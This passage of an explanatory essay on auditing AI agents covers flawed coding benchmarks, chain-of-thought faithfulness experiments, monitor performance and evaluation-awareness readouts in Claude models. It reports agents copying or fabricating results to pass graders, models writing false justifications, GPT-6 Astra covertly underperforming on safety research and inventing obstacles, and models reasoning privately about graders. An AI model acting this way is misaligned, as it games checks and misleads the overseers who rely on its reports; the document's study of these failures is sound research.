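In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. An automatic filter had read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and had flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

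- AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the AI analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The two reviews agreed on the broad types of fault but differed most on tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. False passes may be harder for an AI reviewer to spot than false failures, since a failure leaves an error message to follow up. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the estimate could be too low.

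The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score is itself a sign that something is wrong, because it corresponds to about 587 tasks and the engineers counted only 482 sound ones. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of those passes, which leaves at least 36 on tasks with a different main fault. Using the agents' lower count of broken tasks, at least 26 such passes remain.

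Some of those passes may be legitimate, because an overly strict test doesn't reject every correct solution and a model can guess a name. But models may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

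### Reading agent logs across several benchmarks

All of these examples are about software, and METR and OpenAI each investigated because they already suspected a problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is broader, covering 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The researchers used Docent, the transcript-search program that Transluce also used on o3, to have GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks and answer specific questions about each run.

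They found eight cases in which an agent doing web research came across the benchmark's answer online. The paper describes three of them, and in two the agent carried on without using the answer, so not all eight were false passes. Someone who searched the tool traces only for visits to the page with the answer would have counted those two cases as cheating.

Shortcuts also appeared in CORE-Bench, where an agent must rerun the code from a research paper and report the results. Some agents guessed the results from general knowledge, or put made-up numbers into the code when they couldn't get it to run. The grader in such a benchmark compares the reported result with the right one, so a correct guess passes.

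Kapoor and colleagues also found many failures that may not have been the model's fault. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. In CORE-Bench, such obstacles appeared in 40.3% of failed runs and 10.6% of successful ones.

The gap was wider for AssistantBench, the web research benchmark, with obstacles in 56.4% of failures and 2.3% of successes. But that comparison is less informative than it looks, because an obstacle counted on AssistantBench only if the run ended without a final answer. Such a run has almost no chance of success, whatever caused it to end. The gap on the other benchmarks doesn't prove that the obstacles caused the failures either. The researchers note that to show this, they would have to restart each run from the point of failure with the obstacle removed,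 which they couldn't afford to do.

In other cases, conflicting instructions were to blame. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the harness required them to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they couldn't answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer, although the agents had done roughly what the benchmark required.

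The most expensive fault was in τ-Bench Airline. Its official software includes an agent that sees a few worked examples before it starts. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they found from the logs that the examples came from the test itself, and they threw out all those results. The scores wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent that has seen some of the answers can score well without being more capable.

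These counts depend on how well GPT-5 read the transcripts. The researchers checked samples of its findings by hand for three of their questions, and between 87% and 100% were correct. They didn't check its findings on cheating, and they didn't measure how many cases it missed on any question. The eight discovered answers are therefore a minimum and can't be turned into a rate. Such a reader can do better if it is told how the benchmark's authors meant the task to be solved. NIST, the agency that hosts CAISI, reports that its own transcript tool recognised shortcuts more reliably with that information.

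### Would a better check of the final state be enough?

A benchmark designer might object that all this is a reason to build better graders, not to read transcripts. If a test checks everything that matters and the software passes, it shouldn't matter how the agent wrote it. Transcripts are long, reviewers disagree about them, and an agent's written reasoning may not be faithful. On this view, the money for reading thousands of runs would be better spent on writing proper tests.

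Some of the faults above do support this. Anyone who compares the Pylint tests with the description can see, without reading any runs, that the description omits the function name the tests require. A grader that restored the company's original test before running it would also have caught the invented billing agent.

In practice, though, people often find out that a check is bad by looking at what agents did with it. Noticing that a test has rejected a correct solution is much easier than foreseeing every correct solution it might reject. Three experts approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified before it went into use, but at least 82 faulty ones got through. OpenAI found those by starting from problems that o3 kept failing. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's filter used the models' attempts and failure records.

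Even a better check of the final state also can't distinguish a fix that a model copied from one that it worked out if the code is identical. The difference may not matter to a customer who only wants working software. But METR wanted to know how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could manage, and a copied solution is useless for that purpose.

The same applies to failures. An agent whose browser crashed and an agent that didn't know what to do may both leave an empty answer. These failures need different remedies, and auditors can distinguish them only with a record of the run. Failures can even be deliberate. In a progress report, METR (2026) says it runs automatic monitors for both cheating and deliberate underperformance.

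A score can also hide damage outside the part of the environment that the grader checks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details on the way to a wrong answer. They saw agents in the airline test book flights with the wrong card. Kirgis and colleagues count such hidden dangerous actions among their main reasons for requiring log analysis. A more thorough check could cover card payments, but only if its designer thought of them, whereas someone reading the transcript can notice harm that nobody anticipated.

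But transcripts won't reveal every false pass. GPT-5.2 happened to write down what it remembered about Django. If it had typed the right parameter without comment, its transcript would have looked like the work of a very good programmer. OpenAI needed a separate test of the models' memory to find out how widespread the problem was.

Some benchmarks now require transcripts as well as scores. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, requires a transcript of every passing run on its leaderboard and gives zero to runs that exploited a loophole. This should catch some false passes, but the rule doesn't cover failed runs, which an auditor would have to check for correct solutions that the grader rejected.

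## Visible reasoning against known causes and recorded actions

Even a complete transcript may omit what caused a model's answer, and an auditor who doesn't know the cause can't check the transcript against it.

Researchers can test visible reasoning against a known cause by adding something to a prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Other experiments test whether a reviewer with the record of an agent's actions catches more violations when it can also read the agent's reasoning. In a British test from late 2026, the reviewer did much worse when it could read the reasoning.

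### The hint experiment

The best-known experiment with a supplied cause comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. As Amii's *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from a Canadian research institute, describes it, the researchers injected small hints into the prompts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example (C).
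2. Ask the same question again with a hint toward another option. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. See whether the answer has changed to (A). If it has, treat the hint as the cause.
4. Search the visible reasoning for a mention of the hint.

According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

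The third step can go wrong because a model can also change its answer by chance. The LessWrong post notes that models switch to the hinted option significantly more often than to the others, so the hints clearly have an effect, but some of the switches would have happened anyway. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 120 questions and to each of the two remaining options on 20. Then about 20 of the 120 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. If the model mentioned the hint in 30 cases, its rate would be 25% of all 120 switches, but 30% of the 100 that the hint caused. Chance switches make the model's rate look somewhat lower than it is, but they can't explain most of the missing mentions.

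Exame reports that in another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of recording that they had used the hints. A false justification is worse for an auditor than a missing one, because it gives her a reason to stop looking when she would otherwise know to look elsewhere.

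### How to count a mention

The mention rate depends on whether one searches the model's thinking or its answer. A reasoning model usually writes a long passage of thinking and then a shorter answer with its own explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. It mentioned the hint only in its answer in 0.5% of cases and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves 32.3% in which it mentioned the hint in both. A reader of the thinking would therefore have found a mention of the hint in about 88% of cases, and a reader of the answer alone in about 33%.

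The 88% is far above Anthropic's figures, but the two studies used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful. The gap between thinking and answer is more useful to an auditor, who loses most of the mentions if a provider withholds the thinking.

A missing mention of a hint can be weighed like a missing tool call, with the mention rate (how often the model mentions hints it has used) in place of coverage. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that the hint decided the answer, and the model never mentions hints it hasn't used. A missing mention then lowers that chance only to 43% if the mention rate is 25%, but to about 11% if the rate is 88%.

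Someone also has to decide what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports two automatic methods of doing this for the same types of hint. One uses Anthropic's model Sonnet as the judge.

| Type of hint | Responses judged by Sonnet | Mention rate according to Sonnet | Mention rate according to the other pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
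| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sycophancy hints, such as the professor's opinion, have the second-lowest mention rate under one method and the highest under the other. The gap is 43.4 percentage points, or roughly 880 disagreements over 2,034 responses. Perhaps some responses mention the professor's opinion but not that it decided the answer, and the two methods classify these responses differently. A mention rate means little unless the reader knows how mentions were judged.

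Differences between judges don't explain all the variation. With Sonnet as the only judge, the rate for consistency hints was 13.9% for the model Step-3.5-Flash, less than half the average. Sonnet also found more mentions of hints that involve breaking a rule (the grader and unethical types) than of hints that apply social pressure. The rule-breaking hints matter most to an auditor, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found some of its widest gaps between thinking and answer for unethical hints. With some models, someone who read only the answer would miss nearly all mentions of these hints.

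The experiment also leaves out every case in which the answer didn't change. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases. Earlier work had counted all of these as faithful, but many models didn't mention the hint here either. It's hard to say how much that matters, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the hint and had nothing to report, or considered and rejected it and left that reasoning out.

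### Is an omission unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's visible reasoning doesn't mention a known cause of its behavior. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating visible reasoning as a way to interpret a model. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in their models or datasets treated it this way, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 on medical AI.

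Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026), reply that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a model that reads the professor's opinion might look for arguments in favour of (A), find a good one and choose (A) because of it. The written argument would then have led to the answer, although the model wouldn't have looked for it without the hint. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test had classed as unfaithful passed other measures of faithfulness.

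Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models consistently leave out the hint. They generated 128 responses to each question and looked at those that switched to the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* such responses mentions the hint. If omission is partly random, this chance should rise as *k* grows. With a professor's hint, it rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 for Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models.

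A model can score 0.9 even if it rarely mentions the hint. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but an auditor usually has one transcript of the run she is investigating, and a single response from such a model would omit the hint 87% of the time.

For two other kinds of hint, black squares and metadata, more responses made little difference. This suggests that for any given question the models mentioned the hint either almost always or almost never, so luck can't be the main reason for the omissions. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models process these hints differently from a professor's opinion.

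The disagreement is partly about which question the auditor wants to answer. Reasoning that omits a hint may be good evidence of whether the written argument contributed to the answer, but it can badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The billing company has the second kind of question, because it wants to know what made its test-repair agent change the expected figure. Zaman and Srivastava's reply also doesn't cover the experiment with rewarded wrong answers, in which the models gave false reasons.

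### Clues that a model can use only in writing

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) objects to the hint experiment for another reason. It accepts that readers can't take everything in visible reasoning at face value, but argues that the text can still be useful for monitoring. METR thinks of the text as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks that need planning or memory, not as the model's account of itself. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy a professor's answer, so there's little reason to expect its visible reasoning to mention the professor.

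METR therefore studied clues to questions that the models couldn't otherwise answer. Some clues are hard to use, such as one that gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation. A model that can't do the calculation without intermediate steps has to write them down, so a reader can see that it used the clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

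This is encouraging for audits of long and complicated plans, which a model probably can't carry out without writing out its reasoning. It's less relevant to small decisions. The test-repair agent changed a figure by one cent without mentioning it, and METR's result doesn't rule this out because such a change takes hardly any planning. METR's experiments also predate the newest models, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

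The hint experiment can be uninformative for newer models. The LessWrong post quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly ever. Ignoring a misleading hint is good behaviour, but it leaves researchers with few changed answers to examine. If a model switches to the hinted option on 25 questions and to each of the other options on 20, most of the 25 switches are probably chance. The rate at which the model mentions the hint in those 25 cases is then almost no evidence about faithfulness.

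### Unstated causes in ordinary work

Planted hints are artificial, so it matters whether reasoning is also unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model reached its answer through a plainly illogical step and didn't admit it. Human checkers confirmed such a step in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to 5 of 114 questions with thinking mode and 13 of 69 without it. For DeepSeek R1, they confirmed one in 2 of 172.

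The researchers then tested whether the models knew that these steps were illogical by showing each model its own work in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode flagged all 5 confirmed cases, but it also flagged 47 of the other 109 questions. The researchers conclude that the strongest models are aware of their errors. The false alarms weaken the evidence for this, and a model that can find a mistake on a second reading may still have missed it the first time.

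OpenAI found an influence that an agent hadn't stated when its researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra performing strangely on safety research. In OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most sessions where this happened, its visible reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned.

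To test whether the topic of the work was the cause, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. As in the hint experiment, the researchers changed one thing, so they could attribute the difference to it.

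The comparison doesn't show that the model was deliberately sabotaging the research. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model may have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse openly. Mowshowitz adds that the reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI's comparison also shows only an average effect over many tasks, so an auditor with one poor piece of safety work still couldn't tell whether the description had made it poor. This limit matters less in the hint experiment, where each changed answer points to a particular response.

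### A reviewer that missed more with the reasoning

An auditor doesn't always need to know what caused an action. If an agent has broken a rule, it may be enough for a reviewer to notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, examined this with two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra had committed violations in a security simulation, which involved no real systems, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, reviewed the records.

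Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violating records when it saw only the actions. When it saw the full reasoning along with all the actions, it missed 51%.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the number of records in this comparison or explain why the reviewer did worse. Without the number, readers can't tell how precise the result is. If both percentages come from the same number of records, that number could be as small as 37, with 7 missed in one condition and 19 in the other. A rough 95% interval for the increase would then run from 12 to 53 percentage points. With 400 records, it would run from about 26 to 38.

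So chance is an unlikely explanation even for a small sample, as long as the records are independent, which they may not be. If the simulation produced many near-copies of one violation, the reviewer could have repeated a single mistake, and the result would be weak evidence about other violations.

Exame gives only the share of violations that the reviewer missed. It would also help to know how often the reviewer flagged records without a violation. Suppose 100 records contained violations and 900 did not, and the reviewer falsely flagged 200 of the 900 when it saw only the actions but 20 when it could also read the reasoning. Then 81 of its 281 flags would be correct without the reasoning (29%), and 49 of 69 with it (71%). A company with few people to check flags might prefer the reviewer that reads the reasoning, even though it misses more violations. If false alarms didn't fall, though,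 the reasoning plainly made the reviewer worse.

Several things could have caused the decline. The reasoning may have contained an innocent explanation that the reviewer accepted, much as Anthropic at first accepted Claude Mythos 5's statements that the internet was a simulation. The extra text may have distracted the reviewer from the actions. Or the reviewer may have interpreted its job differently once it had the reasoning and excused violations that looked accidental.

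Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations. If text of the same length on an unrelated subject caused as many misses, distraction would be the likely cause. If only the agent's own reasoning caused them, researchers could compare the reviewer's comments on the same record in both conditions to see whether the reviewer had repeated the agent's justification. They could also ask separately whether a violation occurred and whether the agent intended it.

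AISI raised the possibility of correlated failures, since models from the same family may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. But a shared blind spot for certain actions can't explain the result by itself. Both conditions used the same reviewer and the same agent, so the blind spot should also have caused misses when the reviewer saw only the actions. Being from the same family would have to affect how the reviewer judges the reasoning in particular, for instance because it more readily accepts arguments that it might have written itself.

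The obvious test is to repeat the comparison with a reviewer from another company. But Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which was the evidence that changed the result. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Until AISI or someone else tries other reviewers, the 51% applies only to one pair of models in one simulation.

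### When the reasoning helped

Other results favour giving the reviewer the reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments to measure how well monitors can use visible reasoning, and found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. The evaluations cover many more settings than AISI's simulation, but OpenAI was evaluating its own field's main safety tool, and it used a different baseline.

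OpenAI's finding and AISI's can both be right, because a reviewer who has only an agent's output can learn a great deal from almost any additional source. In AISI's test, the reviewer already had the actions and caught 81% of the violations with them. In the invented test-repair run, a reviewer who saw only the closing message would have no reason to suspect anything. With the tool trace, she would see the edit to the expected figure, and the paragraphs on rounding could then only persuade her that the edit was part of the repair.

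Evidence also suggests that reasoning can help a reviewer who has the actions. Exame mentions research published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in which monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed from the actions alone. It doesn't name the papers or give their figures, so readers can't compare the benefit with AISI's 32-point loss. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his commentary on the system card with AISI's result, accepts that monitors can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they observe both reasoning and actions. That doesn't show that they catch more than they would from the actions alone.

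Reasoning probably helps most when an action looks harmless by itself, such as GPT-5.2's use of the remembered Django parameter. When the action is already suspicious, such as the edit to a test, the reasoning adds less and can make the action seem justified. This would fit the conflicting results, though nobody has shown that it explains them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour "from a model’s reasoning and actions". OpenAI measures it during training and before deployment. An auditor deciding what to show a reviewer also needs a separate test using the actions alone. A monitor might catch 80% of violations when it sees both the reasoning and the actions, but 90% when it sees only the actions. The auditor couldn't tell from the combined figure that adding the reasoning made the monitor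 miss more violations.

Even a good result in such tests has limits. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the limitations of monitoring.

### The same evidence in another form

Visible reasoning gives a reviewer more text and possibly more information. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied what happens when an evaluator gets more text but no new evidence. Their agent used PubMed, a database of medical literature, to work on 100 questions about biomedical research, each with three possible answers plus "none of the above". Each run had 11 steps, such as planning, retrieving articles and revising a draft.

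A language model scored how strongly the agent's state supported the correct answer before and after each step. The step's value is the score after it minus the score before it, which is positive if the step seems to have brought the agent closer to the correct answer and negative if it seems to have moved the agent further away.

Zhang and Li had the evaluator score each step in two forms. In the direct form, it saw the recorded state. In the other form, it saw the same state together with a description that another model had written from it. They give an invented example of how the two forms can conflict:

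| What the evaluator sees | Score before retrieval | Score after retrieval | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded state | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recorded state and a model's description | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The agent did exactly the same thing in both rows. The conflict is visible only with all four scores. Comparing the direct score before retrieval (−0.2) with the score after retrieval that included a description (+0.1) would show a gain of 0.3, which mixes the effect of retrieval with the effect of the added description.

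In the experiment, scores from the two forms disagreed about whether a step had helped or harmed in 48.3% of comparisons. When Zhang and Li repeated the scoring in the same form, the scores disagreed in only 0.3%. An auditor who checked the evaluator's reliability by running it twice on the same form would have found it almost perfectly consistent, but would not have learned that its scores depended on the form of the evidence.

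The added description made the evaluator stricter on some steps and more lenient on others. Of the 468 steps on which the forms disagreed in the same direction every time, the direct form was positive for 218 and negative for 250. The average value of a step, however, fell from +0.163 in the direct form to −0.160 with the description. These values are differences in log odds, so an average step multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 1.18 in the direct form and 0.85 with the description. This reversal depends on the mix of questions. When Zhang and Li gave each of the four answer options equal weight, the average for the direct form was close to zero.

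They suspected that the descriptions were making unsupported answers look supported. To test this, they produced new descriptions for the 100 retrieval steps. The agent had found no articles before retrieval, yet 97 of the 100 descriptions contained claims of support for at least one of the three concrete answers. If the evaluator treats such a claim as evidence, its score is high before the agent finds any, and retrieval seems to help little or even do harm.

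Zhang and Li then instructed the describing model to use only explicit evidence and to mark missing support as missing. The model no longer claimed support before anything had been retrieved. For the 65 steps that retrieved something, the average value rose from −1.915 to +3.894. When verbatim excerpts from the recorded state replaced the description, the average was +1.453.

This is good evidence that unsupported claims in a description can distort a judgment, but it doesn't prove that they caused the disagreement in the main experiment. The follow-up allowed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 128 in the main experiment. Nobody checked the shorter descriptions for unsupported claims. The instruction also changed several things at once. All 100 tasks came from one agent workflow, so the 48.3% figure may be quite different in other workflows.

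The study also does not explain AISI's result, because its evaluator judged progress toward an answer, not violations, and a separate model wrote the extra text. An agent's own reasoning may contain information that the actions lack, which is the main reason for reading it. But the study does show that text that adds no evidence can change a reviewer's judgment. An auditor who gives a reviewer a model's summary of the test-repair run should therefore expect the wording to affect the reviewer's judgment, and can check this by having the same reviewer judge the run from verbatim excerpts of the trace.

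## Internal readouts against visible reasoning: evaluation awareness in Claude models

An internal readout doesn't depend on what a model writes, so it can reveal something the visible reasoning leaves out. Anthropic uses readouts to look for evaluation awareness in its Claude models and publishes the findings in system cards, the reports that accompany each new model.

A typical alignment test gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of one set of tests. The tests used extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, and in many runs the model wrote that it was being tested. All the tests were variants of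 three basic stories, so Anthropic presumed that the model was also aware in the runs where it didn't say so. Internal readouts offer a way to check that presumption.

### From activations to a score

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and does so again at every layer of the network. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A simple readout for "this is a test" takes four steps:

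1. Collect labelled examples, such as transcripts from tests and from real use.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average for real use from the average for tests. The result is a direction that points from one group toward the other.
4. Measure how far the activations for a new text lie along that direction.

Suppose there were only two dimensions, and the test examples averaged (5, 4) and the real ones (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A new text's score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4, and a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. A new text at (5, 2) scores 5.2, so the readout classes it as a test.

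A linear probe works much the same way, except that training chooses the weights that best separate the examples. Features are also directions in the activations, but a second network finds them without any labels. Somebody then looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "fictional content". That name is a guess about the feature's meaning, whereas a researcher training a probe chooses the concept first and then finds a direction for it.

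Anthropic has also trained a model to put activations into words. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an independent set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes this "activation verbalizer" as an earlier version of Mythos Preview that summarises the meaning of the activations at one token. The notes warn that it may make things up, and say that Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it keeps appearing at different positions. Repetition guards against random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the verbalizer tends to mention tests, just as the describing model in Zhang and Li's experiment tended to claim support.

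### Steering

A high score shows only that the representation was present. Suppose a model refuses to blackmail someone while the "test" direction is strong. It may have refused because it recognised a test. Or the scenario may have been so extreme that it looked artificial, but the model would have refused even without recognising a test.

Steering can help separate these explanations. Researchers suppress or amplify a direction in the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. In the two-dimensional example, moving the text at (5, 2) back by 3.8 along the direction puts it at (1.96, −0.28), where it scores 1.4, the average for real use. The prompt is the same, so if the model behaves differently over many runs, the intervention caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, for the same reason that a planted hint is better evidence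 of a cause than a hint that happened to be in the prompt.

The intervention may still do more than the researchers intended. A large push can impair a model's thinking in general, and that alone may make it misbehave. Participants in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* debate whether suppression merely impairs the model, and Ivanov quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports using random directions as a control. If a random push of the same size does no harm, general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the control can't show that the "test" direction carries only information about tests. If that direction also carries some of the model's caution, suppressing it would worsen behaviour even in a model that never suspected a test, and a random push would hardly affect that caution.

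Steering can also show that a direction's label is a poor guide to its effects. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who felt them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, steering the model toward positive emotions increased its destructive actions and steering it toward negative ones reduced them, the opposite of what someone might well have predicted from the labels alone.

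### What suppression did to Claude's behaviour

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes an early use of steering against evaluation awareness. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes the experiment in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic identified features that had become much stronger during alignment training. Many had names connected with artificial situations, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine generated text". When Anthropic suppressed some of these features, the model wrote much less about being tested and misbehaved more.

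Hobbhahn says we would expect this if the features had been causing the model to behave well in tests. That is probably part of the explanation, but the way Anthropic chose the features allows another. They had all grown during alignment training, so suppressing them might undo some of that training, whether or not it had anything to do with tests. On the chart that Hobbhahn describes, suppression moved the model toward its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. One of the features, named "rationalism and AI safety", may have carried knowledge of how a safe model should act. It would help to see the effect of suppressing features that grew just as much but have nothing to do with tests.

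When Anthropic suppressed three directions that represent being tested inside Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. Anthropic repeated the experiment with the same three directions in Claude Opus 4.7, according to that model's system card. Suppressing them affected deception and the omission of important information slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the effect modest overall. In June 2026, Anthropic also described the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest, although that model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones.

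A modest effect is reassuring only if the suppression worked. The model may have several internal representations of being tested, and if researchers suppress only some of them, the rest can still influence its behaviour, which would make the measured effect too small. The measured effect could also be too large if the suppressed directions also represent caution, so it isn't safe to treat the figure as an upper or lower bound.

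### How often the text and the readouts agreed

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the same set of independent notes, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more written comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model words them, and didn't find a large change in how the model reasons about tests. So the number of comments can rise without the model becoming more suspicious.

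The readouts suggested much more awareness than the text did. *Section 4a*, another part of the notes, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the audit transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness* also gives figures for single turns of the conversation, which come to the following for every 1,000 turns:

| | Text mentions a test | Text doesn't mention a test |
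|---|---|---|
| Readout indicates awareness | 3 | 65 |
| Readout doesn't indicate awareness | 8 | 924 |

The readout indicated awareness in 68 turns, but the text mentioned a test in only 3 of them. An auditor who relied on the text would have missed about 96% of the turns the readout flagged. This is the usual argument for readouts, and it's strong if the readout is accurate.

But the readout also missed 8 of the 11 turns in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. If it can miss a stated suspicion, it presumably misses some unstated ones too. The two sources do overlap more than they would by chance: if they were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one turn in 1,000 to show both signs, and 3 did. Still, each source misses much of what the other catches, so an auditor who has both should count the 8 turns as well as the 65.

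Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since a model might form a suspicion in one turn and mention it in the next. A model might also write "this could be a test" as a stock phrase, without the idea affecting anything else. Lowering the readout's threshold would probably catch more of the 8, but it would also flag more turns in which nothing else suggests awareness.

### A number that combines presence and effect

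Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) reports evaluation awareness in 43% of the audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview doesn't belong in this series because the newer figures measure something else.

For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts show no sign of awareness. From 2 to 5, the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A transcript counts toward the 43% only if it scores at least 6, which requires evidence in the readouts linking the awareness to a concrete choice. A transcript in which the model clearly recognised a test but behaved as it would have anyway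 should score 5 or less, so the share of transcripts with any awareness could be much higher than 43%.

cheema complains that the card doesn't make this clear, and that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The second complaint is the more serious. If awareness really shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, it matters a great deal whether the model became more careful or less, and by how much. The score also depends on a judge's opinion that a state and a choice are connected. Steering could test this directly, by suppressing the state in a sample of those transcripts and checking whether the model makes a different choice.

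Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements are imperfect. Its 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Work done with a grader in mind

Readouts also suggest that Claude models sometimes think about graders without saying so. *Section 4a* reports that Mythos Preview occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, and even about how to obscure something, without mentioning any of this in its scratchpad.

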